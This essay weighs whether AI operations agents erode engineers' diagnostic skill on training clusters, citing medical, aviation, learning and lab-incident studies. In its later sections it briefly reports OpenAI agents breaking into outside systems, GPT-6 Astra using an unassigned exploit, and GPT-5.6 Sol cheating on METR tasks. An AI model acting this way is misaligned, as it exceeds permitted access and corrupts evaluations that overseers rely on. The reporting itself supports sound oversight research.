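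The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the later period (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

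This kind of comparison attributes to the AI the effects of everything that changed between the two periods. To isolate the AI's effect, the study would have needed similar doctors who worked through the same months without it. In January 2022 Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), says the heavier workload could be the cause. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. For more than a third of the patients, the records don't show why they had the examination.

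Chance may also have contributed. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, as would be expected if their rates had been unusually high by chance in the first three months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

Even if the AI was responsible, disuse is an unlikely explanation. The doctors performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. They had 28 years of experience on average, and it's hard to see how they could have lost a skill in three months while using it nearly as often as before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change in attention or habit, which might need a remedy quite different from more practice.

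Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% of those without AI a few months earlier, which also suggests a wider cause. If only their unaided detection had become worse, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. Lower rates both with and without AI fit a change in patients or workload at least as well as a loss of skill, although doctors who had become less attentive might have done worse with AI too.

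In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably handles part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to the letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to draw definitive conclusions.

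A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the shares were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results had changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

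This trial also has weaknesses. It had no doctors who never used AI, and it ran for more than three years, so the less experienced doctors could have improved for other reasons, which would hide a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The AI gave the experienced doctors no measurable help, so they had little reason to depend on it. Their confidence interval extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a substantial loss. That fall is nearly as large as the one in Poland, so the two studies don't really contradict each other.

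Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the time of the last test. Any harm may therefore disappear once people stop using the tool. For clusters, this would be only a little reassuring, because a lab with a good operations agent will keep using it. Its engineers will be in the same position as the Polish doctors, who were used to having help but had to work without it on some days.

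A larger study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline. It followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the weaker ones didn't change significantly. The study didn't assign AI at random, and doctors could have improved over three years for many other reasons.

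The colonoscopy studies don't establish that AI causes skill decay. Spotting a growth on a screen is also more like noticing that a loss curve looks odd than like finding the cause of a failure. The pilots in the simulator almost always noticed that something was wrong when their instruments were faulty.

### Newcomers who learn with AI

The evidence about learning is stronger because some researchers have randomly assigned who gets AI. In a 2026 experiment from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn a new programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster, according to the review in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation, so if the scores were normally distributed, the average engineer without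 AI would have done better than 77% of those with it.

The experiment assigned access to AI at random, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the result. But the engineers chose how to use it. Screen recordings showed that those who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn, while those who delegated the work learned less. Motivation may explain this difference, since more motivated engineers may have been more likely to stay engaged. The experiment also covers only the first encounter with one library, so it can't show whether the gap would close or widen over a year of work.

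Later experiments had mixed results. In a study of 211 participants with a supervised test, described in the same review, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations of concepts. People who had used the assistant to write text for them lost their gains without it. Another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, found that AI improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

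The way people use AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they have it. This is less certain than it looks, because the researchers didn't randomly assign ways of using AI. If it is true, operations agents are a particularly risky way to learn. When an agent supplies both the cause of a failure and a fix, an engineer with thousands of idle GPUs has a strong reason to accept the answer right away. He could ask the agent to explain its reasoning later, but he doesn't need to do so to resolve the incident.

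*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that people may remember little of the work they do with AI. It compares 29 students who wrote programs with AI and 26 who wrote them without. Two days later, 41% of the students who used AI couldn't recall a single line of their own code, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI had also worked nearly twice as long on one task, which may account for much of the difference. Remembering code isn't the same as being able to debug it, but someone who remembers none of it will have to reread it first.

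A lab could easily overlook such a gap, because newcomers with good tools still get good results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the second. Those who requested it later solved 3.42 items per minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The help may not have caused this difference, since people who were worse at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask for it. But performance with AI systematically overestimated how well people later did alone.

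Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied a similar problem among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted solution when only one has learned anything. Yao had to infer AI use from signs in the practice records, such as more solutions that passed on the first attempt and fewer quick retries while debugging. The results therefore only tentatively suggest that qualifying tests without AI can distinguish people who use it to support their practice from people who use it as a replacement. Still, the number of incidents a lab's newer engineers have closed with an agent is a poor measure of their ability to diagnose failures.

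### Losing track of a run

Endsley and Kiris wrote about the loss of situation awareness under automation in their 1995 work on the out-of-the-loop problem. Gan and Gan cite it for the distinction between situation awareness and practised skill.

Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, although with so few pilots the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

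Casner and colleagues suspect this happens because pilots who habitually stop following the flight when the computer is flying gradually lose the ability to navigate, not because of momentary inattention. If so, loss of situation awareness leads to skill decay over time, and a remedy for one may help with the other. But a correlation can't show which came first. Pilots who were never good at navigation may be less interested in following the flight.

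Automation may also weaken visual attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was looking for polyps. If engineers likewise look only at the charts an agent points out, they may miss a slow server that the agent missed.

An engineer on a cluster will almost certainly lose track of a run, but this usually does little harm. After a night's sleep, he knows less about the run than even a distracted pilot knows about his flight, but he can read the logs while the run is stopped. If this takes half an hour on 9,600 GPUs, it wastes 4,800 GPU-hours, less than half the average GPU time lost to recovering from an invalid loss value at ByteDance. He can't catch up so easily when the run seems healthy, because nothing prompts him to read the logs.

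### What carries over to training clusters

The study of pilots probably applies best to training clusters. Finding a faulty instrument and finding a faulty GPU both require a person to doubt a reading, compare it with others and work out what could explain the difference. Many pilots noticed a problem but failed to compare the readings, though this required no special equipment. An engineer who sees a strange loss curve and keeps searching the code without suspecting the hardware would be making much the same mistake.

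Unlike pilots, who don't build their aircraft, many of the people who train models still write the code, which should reduce the loss of diagnostic skill. Someone who has written the code that exchanges gradients has a good idea of how it can hang. The benefit is small if other people are on call for the hardware, and it will shrink if agents take over the coding as well.

Teamwork should also reduce the loss. In the simulator, where the copilot wasn't allowed to help, nine of the 16 pilots (56%) found the cause of the false heading. If two people worked on a fault together and each had an independent 56% chance of success, at least one would find the cause 81% of the time. With three people, it would be 92%. But the chances aren't independent, because engineers at one lab who have all relied on the same agent will tend to have the same gaps. One colleague with different experience may therefore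 help more than several with the same background. At night, there may be only one or two people to ask.

Rapid change in clusters mostly worsens the loss of diagnostic skill. A pilot may fly the same type of aircraft for many years and keep using what he learned early on, whereas new chips, network designs and training methods keep making cluster engineers' knowledge obsolete. Decay matters slightly less as a result, because nobody needs to diagnose faults in retired hardware. But even the most senior engineers are new to each new system, and if agents handle its failures from the first day, nobody will learn how it fails. The experimental evidence that people fail to acquire skills this way is stronger than the evidence that existing skills decay.

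General habits of diagnosis should last longer than knowledge of particular machines. The ByteDance engineers who restarted ten runs from one checkpoint knew that a software bug usually appears at the same point each time. That will still be true on next year's chips, but people who have never had to tell a bug from a hardware fault may not think of trying such restarts.

A lab may also let skills fade because doing so looks sensible. In Gan and Gan's economic model, an organisation uses both people and an automated checker to find errors, and decides how much to invest in practice. As the checker improves, human skill adds less on ordinary days, so the organisation invests less in it. In their example, an organisation with a very good checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but keeps no routine practice and finds only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker,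 it finds 86.8% on ordinary days and 75.0% after a failure. These percentages follow from assumptions that Gan and Gan chose, so they don't predict results at any lab. The failure figures also assume that the checker stops working completely, and the gap between the two organisations shrinks to 6 points after ten periods of retraining. A lab whose agent goes down for an afternoon could wait for it to come back. An agent that keeps running but gives the wrong answer would be harder to deal with, since nobody would know to start retraining.

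Experienced engineers may lose some diagnostic skill, but probably not much as long as they keep building and changing the systems they look after. The larger risk is that their successors never learn to diagnose failures, particularly at labs where one group writes the training code and another answers the alerts. In most incidents, this lack of skill would set training back by hours rather than weeks, though the delay could be much longer with silent data corruption.

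### An experiment with injected faults

None of the experiments described here tested people who run training clusters, but such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers would put known faults into a small test cluster and measure how well engineers diagnose them without agents. Labs already know how to create such faults, since Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs to test its own detector.

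The engineers should differ in how much they have practised recently, and chance should decide who practises. If engineers chose for themselves, the better ones might choose to diagnose failures more often, which is the same difficulty as with the logic puzzles. Everyone could receive the same past incident each week for six months. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would have to find the cause themselves before they saw the agent's answer, and the other half would read the answer straight away. Everyone would take a test before and after the six months, so the study would have both the earlier scores that Casner and colleagues lacked and the comparison group that Budzyń and colleagues lacked.

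The faults should include a worn network link, a GPU that occasionally returns wrong numbers and a bug in the data-loading code. Some should resemble the weekly incidents and others should be new to everyone, because practice on familiar faults may not help with unfamiliar ones. A few cases should have no fault, only an odd but harmless jump in the loss. Otherwise, an engineer who always blamed the hardware would appear to be good at finding bad GPUs. Gan and Gan likewise want tests to count false alarms as well as missed errors.

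For each fault, the researchers would record whether the engineer found the cause, how long it took, and how many healthy machines he removed while looking. To measure situation awareness separately, they could have engineers follow some runs for a day before the fault appears and join others without preparation. If the day of preparation removed most of the difference between the two groups, the unpractised engineers would need better logs and handovers more than practice. For newcomers, the researchers would need a separate experiment, in which they randomly assign people to spend their first year with or without an agent's answers.

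The main obstacle is the number of engineers needed. Suppose those who practised find the cause of 77% of the faults, as the pilots did, and the others find 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the study would need about 113 independent diagnoses per group. But diagnoses by the same engineer are correlated, because a good engineer will get most of them right. With eight faults per engineer and a correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 270 diagnoses, or 34 engineers. Few labs are likely to have 68 people on call for training runs, so several would have to take part.

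Computing power is much less of a problem. If each fault occupied 64 GPUs for two hours, both rounds of tests would use about 139,000 GPU-hours, which a 9,600-GPU job uses in less than 15 hours. Some faults appear only at full scale, and the engineers would have to work on those from recordings of real incidents. They could ask for any saved measurement, but they couldn't try a fix.

The result would supply the number needed to compare the hours automation saves with the hours lost to weaker skill. When automation resolves nine failures in ten, engineers without practice would have to take 12.6 hours longer to cancel the saving. If they took only two hours longer, ordinary failures would give a lab no reason to automate less. If they usually failed to recognise silent data corruption at all, the average delay would matter much less than how often such corruption reaches them.

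## Whether AI agents can diagnose failures they have not seen

If an operations agent can diagnose a failure that nobody on the team has seen before, it matters much less whether the engineers could have done so. The agent may recognise a cause that matches nothing in the team's records, because language models are trained on other people's manuals, bug reports and forum posts. A failure that nobody has described anywhere is a harder test, and it is most likely to come from new chips or new training code.

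The most detailed accounts are about online services and AI models from early 2026 or earlier. Later models may lack some of the weaknesses these accounts describe.

### Two incidents at Anthropic

In a talk in March 2026, Palcuie described one investigation that Claude did very well and another that it kept getting wrong. The first began on 31 December 2025, when requests to Claude Opus 4.5 started to fail with internal server errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. He doesn't name the model he used, but it was presumably of the same generation as Opus 4.5. He had given it a file describing the path a request takes through Anthropic's systems, and it had another explaining where the company keeps its data.

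Claude searched the last hour of errors and traced them to code that processes images. The code had been running for weeks without this problem. Claude read some of the failing requests and saw that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all of them had started at about the same time that night. Claude then checked when the accounts had been created and found about 4,000 with the same email pattern and provider, which had signed up at nine a minute. The other 3,800 had sat unused since 28 December. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the server errors, because this was fraud.

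Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to the team that runs the programming interface, and would not have thought to page the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve. In an incident that was new to him, an agent from the end of 2025 could already make a better diagnosis than an experienced engineer. The agent had the advantage that everything the fraudsters did had left a record. It could use each answer to choose the next query, and each query took seconds.

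The diagnosis was also incomplete. Fraud explains who sent the requests, but not why 22 images made the code fail, and somebody still had to fix that.

### Why a lost cache looks like rising demand

The investigation that Claude kept getting wrong concerned a cache. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it needs information about all the earlier ones. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which stay the same as the answer grows, so the server saves them in the KV cache. The server first processes the whole prompt at once to fill the cache, a phase called prefill. After that, it processes only one new token at a time and reads the rest from the cache. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess all the earlier tokens for each new one.

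Suppose 1,000 users have each sent a 10,000-token prompt, and the servers have finished the prefill. Each further step requires the servers to process just one token per user. If the cache is lost, they have to process all 10 million tokens again before anyone gets another word. The servers are then as busy as if another 1,000 users had arrived, even though nobody has sent a new request, and some requests fail because there isn't enough computing power.

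Palcuie's graph of such an incident shows the number of requests roughly doubling when the errors appear, and both later falling together. The count presumably includes prompts that the servers are processing a second time. A real surge in demand would look the same. Every time Palcuie asked Claude about the graph, it answered that demand had risen and that he should add servers. To tell the two causes apart, an engineer has to check something the graph doesn't show, such as the number of requests users sent. If that number hasn't changed, rising demand can't be the cause.

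Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. After he added a note about lost caches to its instructions, Claude understood that situation, but he says it would still confuse correlation with causation in the other 99 situations.

Claude solved the incident that was new to Palcuie but failed to diagnose the cache failure, which he had seen many times. This is surprising if you expect agents to struggle mainly with novel incidents. The cache failure was hard because an obvious explanation, demand, fitted the evidence, so Claude had to doubt that explanation before it had any reason to look further. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Palcuie seems to have asked mainly about the graph, and Claude might have done better if it had started from measurements of the cache. The cases also don't show whether a model from the end of 2026 would still blame demand.

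### What agents have done on training clusters

Microsoft's *SIGMA* gives the fullest description of an agent's method on training clusters. Its system divides the search for a faulty server among three agents. An exploration agent proposes a possible cause, such as a network problem. A data analysis agent then writes code to test it, and scores each server on how much it differs from the other servers in the job and, separately, from its own record in earlier, healthy runs of the same work. A reasoning agent decides whether the scores repeatedly single out one server. If they don't, it tells the exploration agent what is still unclear, and the search continues. Finally, the system removes the suspected server and checks whether the job recovers.

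In July 2025, a job on 2,048 accelerators stopped because its loss had become invalid. The error spread so quickly that many processes reported it, which made its source hard to find. The agents first picked out seven servers whose activity had dropped early. They then searched the logs and measurements of recent jobs and settled on the one whose trouble had begun earliest and that had shown the same odd log entries before. Removing that server confirmed the diagnosis. The Microsoft team calls the error novel, so the agents found the faulty server without a rule for that failure.

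The agents that write new detection rules worked on a memory error that either a user's code or faulty hardware can cause. After three attempts and less than an hour, they had written a rule that distinguished the two causes by combining log messages with memory measurements.

These two successes are all the evidence *SIGMA* offers about the agents' accuracy. The main text presents the agents as part of the platform, but an appendix explains that they were not yet running on the live cluster. Engineers used them offline, as an aid, so the cluster's faster recovery came from fixed rules. The rise in accuracy that *SIGMA* reports, from 45.6% to 87.8%, was for a chatbot that answers users' questions, tested on 90 questions.

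The agents' method also looks for a server that differs from its neighbours or from its own past, so it will miss a fault that all the servers share if the model has never trained successfully. The most wasteful failure that the Microsoft team lists was of this kind. The team had chosen unsuitable starting values for part of a model, and every server applied them correctly. The mistake lost 15 days of training and took 14 days to diagnose.

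The same team also used language models in a less structured way. Some processes kept holding up the others for no apparent reason, and the models helped the team find two causes it had not known about. One was data left in memory by earlier jobs, which the operating system cleared at random moments. The other was Python's automatic memory clean-up, which ran at different times on different machines. After the team fixed both, average training speed rose from 85% to 98% of the peak. This is good evidence that a model can explain a problem that is new to a team, although others already knew about the Python problem, since the training software had a setting for controlling when the clean-up runs.

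Tencent's account is more cautious. Zhou and colleagues write that their tracing system, ARGUS, detects slowdowns and suggests where they come from, but engineers' expertise is still needed to confirm the root cause. They are trying out agents that combine ARGUS's findings with the job's layout and past faults, then run further checks. In their preliminary experience, agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes. If a 10,000-GPU job is running at half speed, finding the cause half an hour sooner saves 2,500 GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many incidents this covers, how often the agents were right or whether any of the faults were new.

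Starting from a detector's findings may not be enough, as one of their cases shows. A job on about 4,000 GPUs was running slower than expected, but none of the three automatic levels of detection raised an alert. People looked through the dashboards and noticed that one GPU typically took 173 milliseconds for a computation that comparable GPUs finished in 92. The software had missed this because images of different shapes routinely caused even larger differences, and because all the GPUs wait for one another at the end of a step, which makes their total times look alike. An agent that waits for an alert would have had nothing to investigate, but one that watches the charts continuously might have noticed the slow GPU, provided it also knew how fast the job should have been.

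### Right answers with incomplete explanations

Research on agents in ordinary online services uses much larger samples. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,000 investigations of faults in a test application made of many small services. Nine agent designs, all using Qwen3.5-Plus, each investigated the same 500 incidents, and one design investigated them again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had to name the faulty service and describe how the fault had spread to the service that raised the alarm.

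The same agent design named the right service in 90.0% of cases with Sonnet 4.6 and 79.2% with Qwen. With Qwen, accuracy fell from 85.5% when the fault had spread through the fewest services to 57.1% when it had spread through the most. With Sonnet, it stayed above 85% throughout, although the percentages suggest that only 21 cases were in the last group. Open-ended investigation also worked better than a fixed procedure. The three best designs with Qwen were general-purpose agents that kept choosing new queries as evidence came in. They scored between 77.6% and 79.6%, while the five designs built specifically for diagnosis scored at most 53.4%. This is encouraging for novel incidents, because a fixed procedure reflects its designer's idea of what can go wrong.

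The explanations were much weaker than the answers. Lu and colleagues scored each agent's account by how well its links between services matched the real ones:

score = 2 × (correct links) ÷ (links the agent reported + links that really existed).

If there are three links and an agent reports three but gets only two right, it scores 2 × 2 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Even when agents had named the right service, no design averaged more than 0.67. Changing the model from Qwen to Sonnet improved the answers by almost 11 percentage points but raised this score only from 0.66 to 0.67. Lu and colleagues also cite another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, in which 76.0% of diagnoses named a correct service but only 61.5% followed a path that the evidence supported.

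An unreliable explanation matters less when the lab only needs to mitigate a failure, which often requires just the name of the faulty server. Diagnosis requires the explanation too. If it is partly wrong, a new engineer who tries to learn from it will pick up its errors, and the agent's answer will be harder to check.

Lu and colleagues found that in 86% of Sonnet's 50 failures, it had misunderstood what a measurement meant, for instance by confusing the service that sent a request with the one that was slow to answer it. In 42% it blamed the most prominent symptom, in 30% it treated silence or missing data as a sign of health, and in 28% it kept an early theory despite later evidence against it. A failure could fall into several of these categories. Treating silence as a sign of health would be particularly risky on a training cluster, where a hung job may write no logs and corrupted numbers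 may raise no alarm.

Some of these habits can be improved. Lu and colleagues gave agents an overview of the available data, a checklist to go through before starting, and instructions to check their conclusion against the evidence before answering. Accuracy rose by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points in all fourteen combinations of agent, model and benchmark that they tried. Palcuie's note about lost caches helped with only one kind of incident, but this advice worked on other systems, so general diagnostic habits seem to carry over for agents as they do for people. However, the agents did not misunderstand measurements any less often.

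The incidents were new to the models, but the kinds of fault may not have been. Researchers created many of the incidents deliberately, and the test systems are public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. The two main models also date from early 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of the year.

### Faults that the measurements miss

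An agent can diagnose only what it can observe. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested 24 older diagnostic methods, which use statistics rather than language models, on a small system that serves an AI model. They overloaded processors, used up memory, delayed network traffic and halved a GPU's power limit, 30 times each. Each time, the methods had to identify which of six components was at fault. A random guess would be right about 17% of the time.

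The best method found the right component in all the processor faults, 93% of the network faults and 70% of the memory faults. For the throttled GPUs, it was right 17% of the time, no better than guessing. No method got more than 37% of those cases right, which is only slightly better than always picking the same worker. Every fault was in one of three worker components, so that approach would be right a third of the time. Several methods scored exactly 33% on nearly every kind of fault, which suggests that they were mostly picking the same worker each time.

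The usual measurement did not reveal the throttled GPUs because it shows whether a GPU is busy, not how fast it works, and a throttled GPU can be busy all the time. In a synchronous training run, the slower steps would at least show that something was wrong. An agent that can run commands could then read the power limit or time a short calculation, which these older methods could not do. But someone has to think of taking these measurements, and an agent that sees a normal reading may not.

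Scheinert and colleagues also examined the errors made by six of the methods. Five regularly blamed the gateway, the component that receives users' requests, because delays elsewhere cause queues there. This is much like mistaking the most noticeable symptom for the cause. The failures of these older methods show that methods developed for ordinary web services can't be assumed to work on GPU systems, though they don't show that current agents would fail.

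### OpenAI's tests on its own bugs

OpenAI used to measure its models on OPQA, a set of problems drawn from research and engineering bottlenecks that had delayed its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the company has stopped using it. A review found that some of the problems were unsolvable under the test conditions, so a model's failures on OPQA are poor evidence of what it can't diagnose.

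OpenAI tests its models on 41 real bugs from its internal research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers between hours and days to solve. In six of the tasks, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour by an AI system, or a badly designed training task, without being told what to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. The score was a meaningful improvement on that of GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, but was still below the level at which OpenAI would begin to suspect that a model has what it calls High capability for AI self-improvement.

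This result and Anthropic's account of how Claude isolated an obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs are the strongest evidence that agents can replace a good deal of diagnostic skill. The bugs were real, came from a leading lab, and had been difficult for experts. With only 41 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 88%, but even 63% would be impressive.

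The result is less informative about the failures that worry operators most. These were bugs in research experiments, and diagnosing a worn cable or a defective GPU may require different evidence and habits. OpenAI's researchers had solved all of the bugs, so the test excludes any that nobody could solve. Another test in the same set has models speed up the training of a small language model on a single GPU, and OpenAI states that success there doesn't demonstrate the ability to run training at the largest scale. OpenAI also doesn't say what happened in the nine unsolved cases. This matters because an agent that confidently names the wrong cause, instead of admitting it is stuck, may lead the team not only to lose time but also to remove healthy machines or go back to the wrong checkpoint.

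### When the agent fails together with the system

According to his speaker biography, Palcuie's job includes having to "fix Claude without Claude" when it goes down. If an agent depends on the system that has broken, the team can't use the agent to diagnose the failure.

Losing the agent during a failure is less of a problem for training than for serving, because the model that investigates a broken training run normally runs on other machines. But the agent may still share a network, a login system or a log store with the cluster. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. If that were the only risk, engineers would have to manage without it in about one serious incident out of 100. If a fifth of serious incidents also cut the agent off, that would rise to about 21 out of 100. An agent's ordinary availability is therefore a poor guide to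 its availability in a crisis. A lab can reduce the risk by keeping a second model and a copy of the logs on separate hardware. Using another company's model would also help, though a lab might not want to show a competitor the details of an unreleased model.

A failure can also remove evidence the agent needs. When Scheinert and colleagues delayed network traffic, the delays also affected the programs collecting the measurements. Some diagnostic methods then failed to reach an answer, and people often had to restart the system. An agent that treats missing data as a sign that the system is healthy would be especially likely to misdiagnose such a failure.

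The lab may even have to stop the agent. After its agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI began to monitor everything its internal Astra agents do, and the monitor pages people who can halt their work. OpenAI also paused any work that didn't meet its new safety requirements. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that during an incident a lab might switch off an agent with broad access to the cluster, perhaps because the agent's own actions had caused the incident.

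Several copies of an agent tend to fail on the same incidents. In one test by Lu and colleagues, an agent was right 43.5% of the time. If its attempts had been independent, at least one of five would have been right in 94% of incidents. The actual figure was 62.3%, because the agent failed nearly every time on some incidents. If five copies give the same answer, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

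Changing the model may help less than changing the way the agent works. Lu and colleagues compared the mix of mistakes that different agents made, using a measure on which 1 means an identical mix. Pairs of agents with the same design but different models scored 0.95 on average, while pairs with different designs scored 0.77. The measure doesn't show whether the agents failed on the same incidents, but the result suggests that a useful second opinion should come from an agent with a different design.

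### How a wrong diagnosis misleads an engineer

Palcuie says that new colleagues are immediately swayed when Claude blames a lack of capacity. The explanation fits the graph, and they have never seen a lost cache produce the same graph. If they add servers, the errors may stop, but they might have stopped anyway, because the servers rebuild the cache as they process the prompts again. The new colleagues would still be more likely to believe Claude next time.

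Human operators also make this mistake. Zhou and colleagues describe a job on about 10,000 GPUs whose steps slowed from roughly 30 seconds to more than 90. The monitoring system reported that a network port was down on one of the affected servers, so operators blamed the network and scheduled a repair. But detailed traces showed that eight GPUs were taking 5.7 times as long as average on a calculation that doesn't use the network. The job recovered as soon as the affected servers were replaced. An agent that blamed the port because of the alert would have made the same mistake, and the operators would have had little reason to question it.

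To correct an agent, an engineer needs to know what else could have caused the same symptoms and which measurement would tell the causes apart. This takes more skill as the agent improves. Suppose an agent is right in 90 out of 100 incidents, and an engineer reviewing its answers recognises half of the wrong ones but also rejects a tenth of the right ones. The engineer will make five justified objections and nine mistaken ones. If the agent improves until it is right in 98 incidents, the same engineer, with the same skill, will make one justified objection and about ten mistaken ones. Colleagues would then have good reason to stop listening. A more practised engineer, who rejects only one right answer in 50, would make one justified objection and about two mistaken ones. Those objections would still be worth a colleague's attention if checking them takes little effort.

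When an agent and an engineer disagree about the cause of a failure, a quick measurement, such as counting the requests that users sent, can often settle the matter. Palcuie takes a similar approach to recent software changes. When Claude says it has found the root cause, he treats its answer as a list of possibilities, and if a change is easy to undo, he undoes it and sees whether the errors stop. On a training cluster, such an experiment may require a restart, which can waste more than a thousand GPU-hours on a large job. An engineer who can rule out a theory by thinking about it is therefore more useful there than on a web service.

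Agents also make inexperienced engineers more effective. When some of Anthropic's servers began to crash, one of Palcuie's colleagues, who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training, pointed Claude at the logs. Claude found the line of code where the crash occurred before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. Palcuie thinks newcomers have an advantage because they don't feel they ought to read the logs by hand, but he also asks what anyone learns from approving a fix that Claude found. An agent can therefore help a new engineer work faster in most incidents, though in a few it can also make the engineer easier to mislead.

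### A test on unseen faults

A test of novel incidents has to prevent the model from answering from memory. OpenAI had this problem when it tested whether models can exploit known security flaws. GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit a flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead. OpenAI also built a version of the test that contains only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

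Labs could do the same with their own failures. Whenever a training run failed in a way that software couldn't resolve, the lab would save every log and measurement from before the engineers began to investigate. Before anyone knew the cause, an agent would name the most likely one, say how confident it was and recommend an action. Once a lasting repair had confirmed the cause, engineers who had not seen the agent's answer would judge whether the incident matched any earlier case. The agent could use general manuals, but not notes the team wrote about the incident afterwards. Some cases should lack important measurements, so that the best answer is to admit uncertainty and ask for a particular check.

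The researchers would have to look for unintended clues as well. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting. The researchers would also have to read how the agent reached its answer, to check whether it cheated. OpenAI reports that the evaluation organisation METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that METR did not consider the result a robust measurement.

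The most useful comparison would be between an agent working alone, the same agent with engineers who regularly diagnose failures themselves, and the same agent with engineers who don't.

| Result on novel incidents | Meaning for the lab |
|---|---|
| The agent alone does as well as it does with either group | Engineers' diagnostic skill matters little while the agent is available |
| Both groups improve on the agent equally | A second look helps, but regular practice doesn't |
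| Only the practised engineers improve on the agent | The lab depends on a skill that automation may be wearing away |

The score should include the harm that the recommended action would have done, because removing a few healthy servers is a much smaller mistake than restarting from a corrupted checkpoint. It should also count confident wrong answers separately. An agent that gave none in 60 novel incidents could still have a true rate as high as 5%. The test would need about 62 familiar and 62 novel incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% on the familiar ones to 70% on the novel ones.

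A single lab is unlikely to collect that many incidents quickly. Even in Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs, the interruptions that engineers found hardest to investigate all came from seven servers. Several labs would have to pool their incidents, or engineers would have to create new faults on hardware released after the model's training data ended.

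## Whether engineers' skill can be kept up and at what price

As long as nobody knows how often agents misdiagnose new kinds of failure in a training run, a lab has reason to keep engineers who can diagnose failures without an agent. These engineers will need practice that their ordinary shifts no longer provide.

### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. She expected some companies to find this laughable and told them to provide simulators instead. A very primitive simulator can teach people the basics of how a process behaves. Still pictures of a control panel are enough to teach them to detect faults that show in the readings at a single moment, but learning to detect faults that show only in how the readings change requires a simulator whose readings change too. Only a highly realistic simulator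 can teach fast, accurate reactions.

Cluster engineers rarely need fast reactions, so they can do without the most expensive kind of practice. A list of error codes is enough to teach someone what code 79 means. An engineer learning to spot a network link that fails more and more often needs weeks of recorded measurements and has to choose which to look at.

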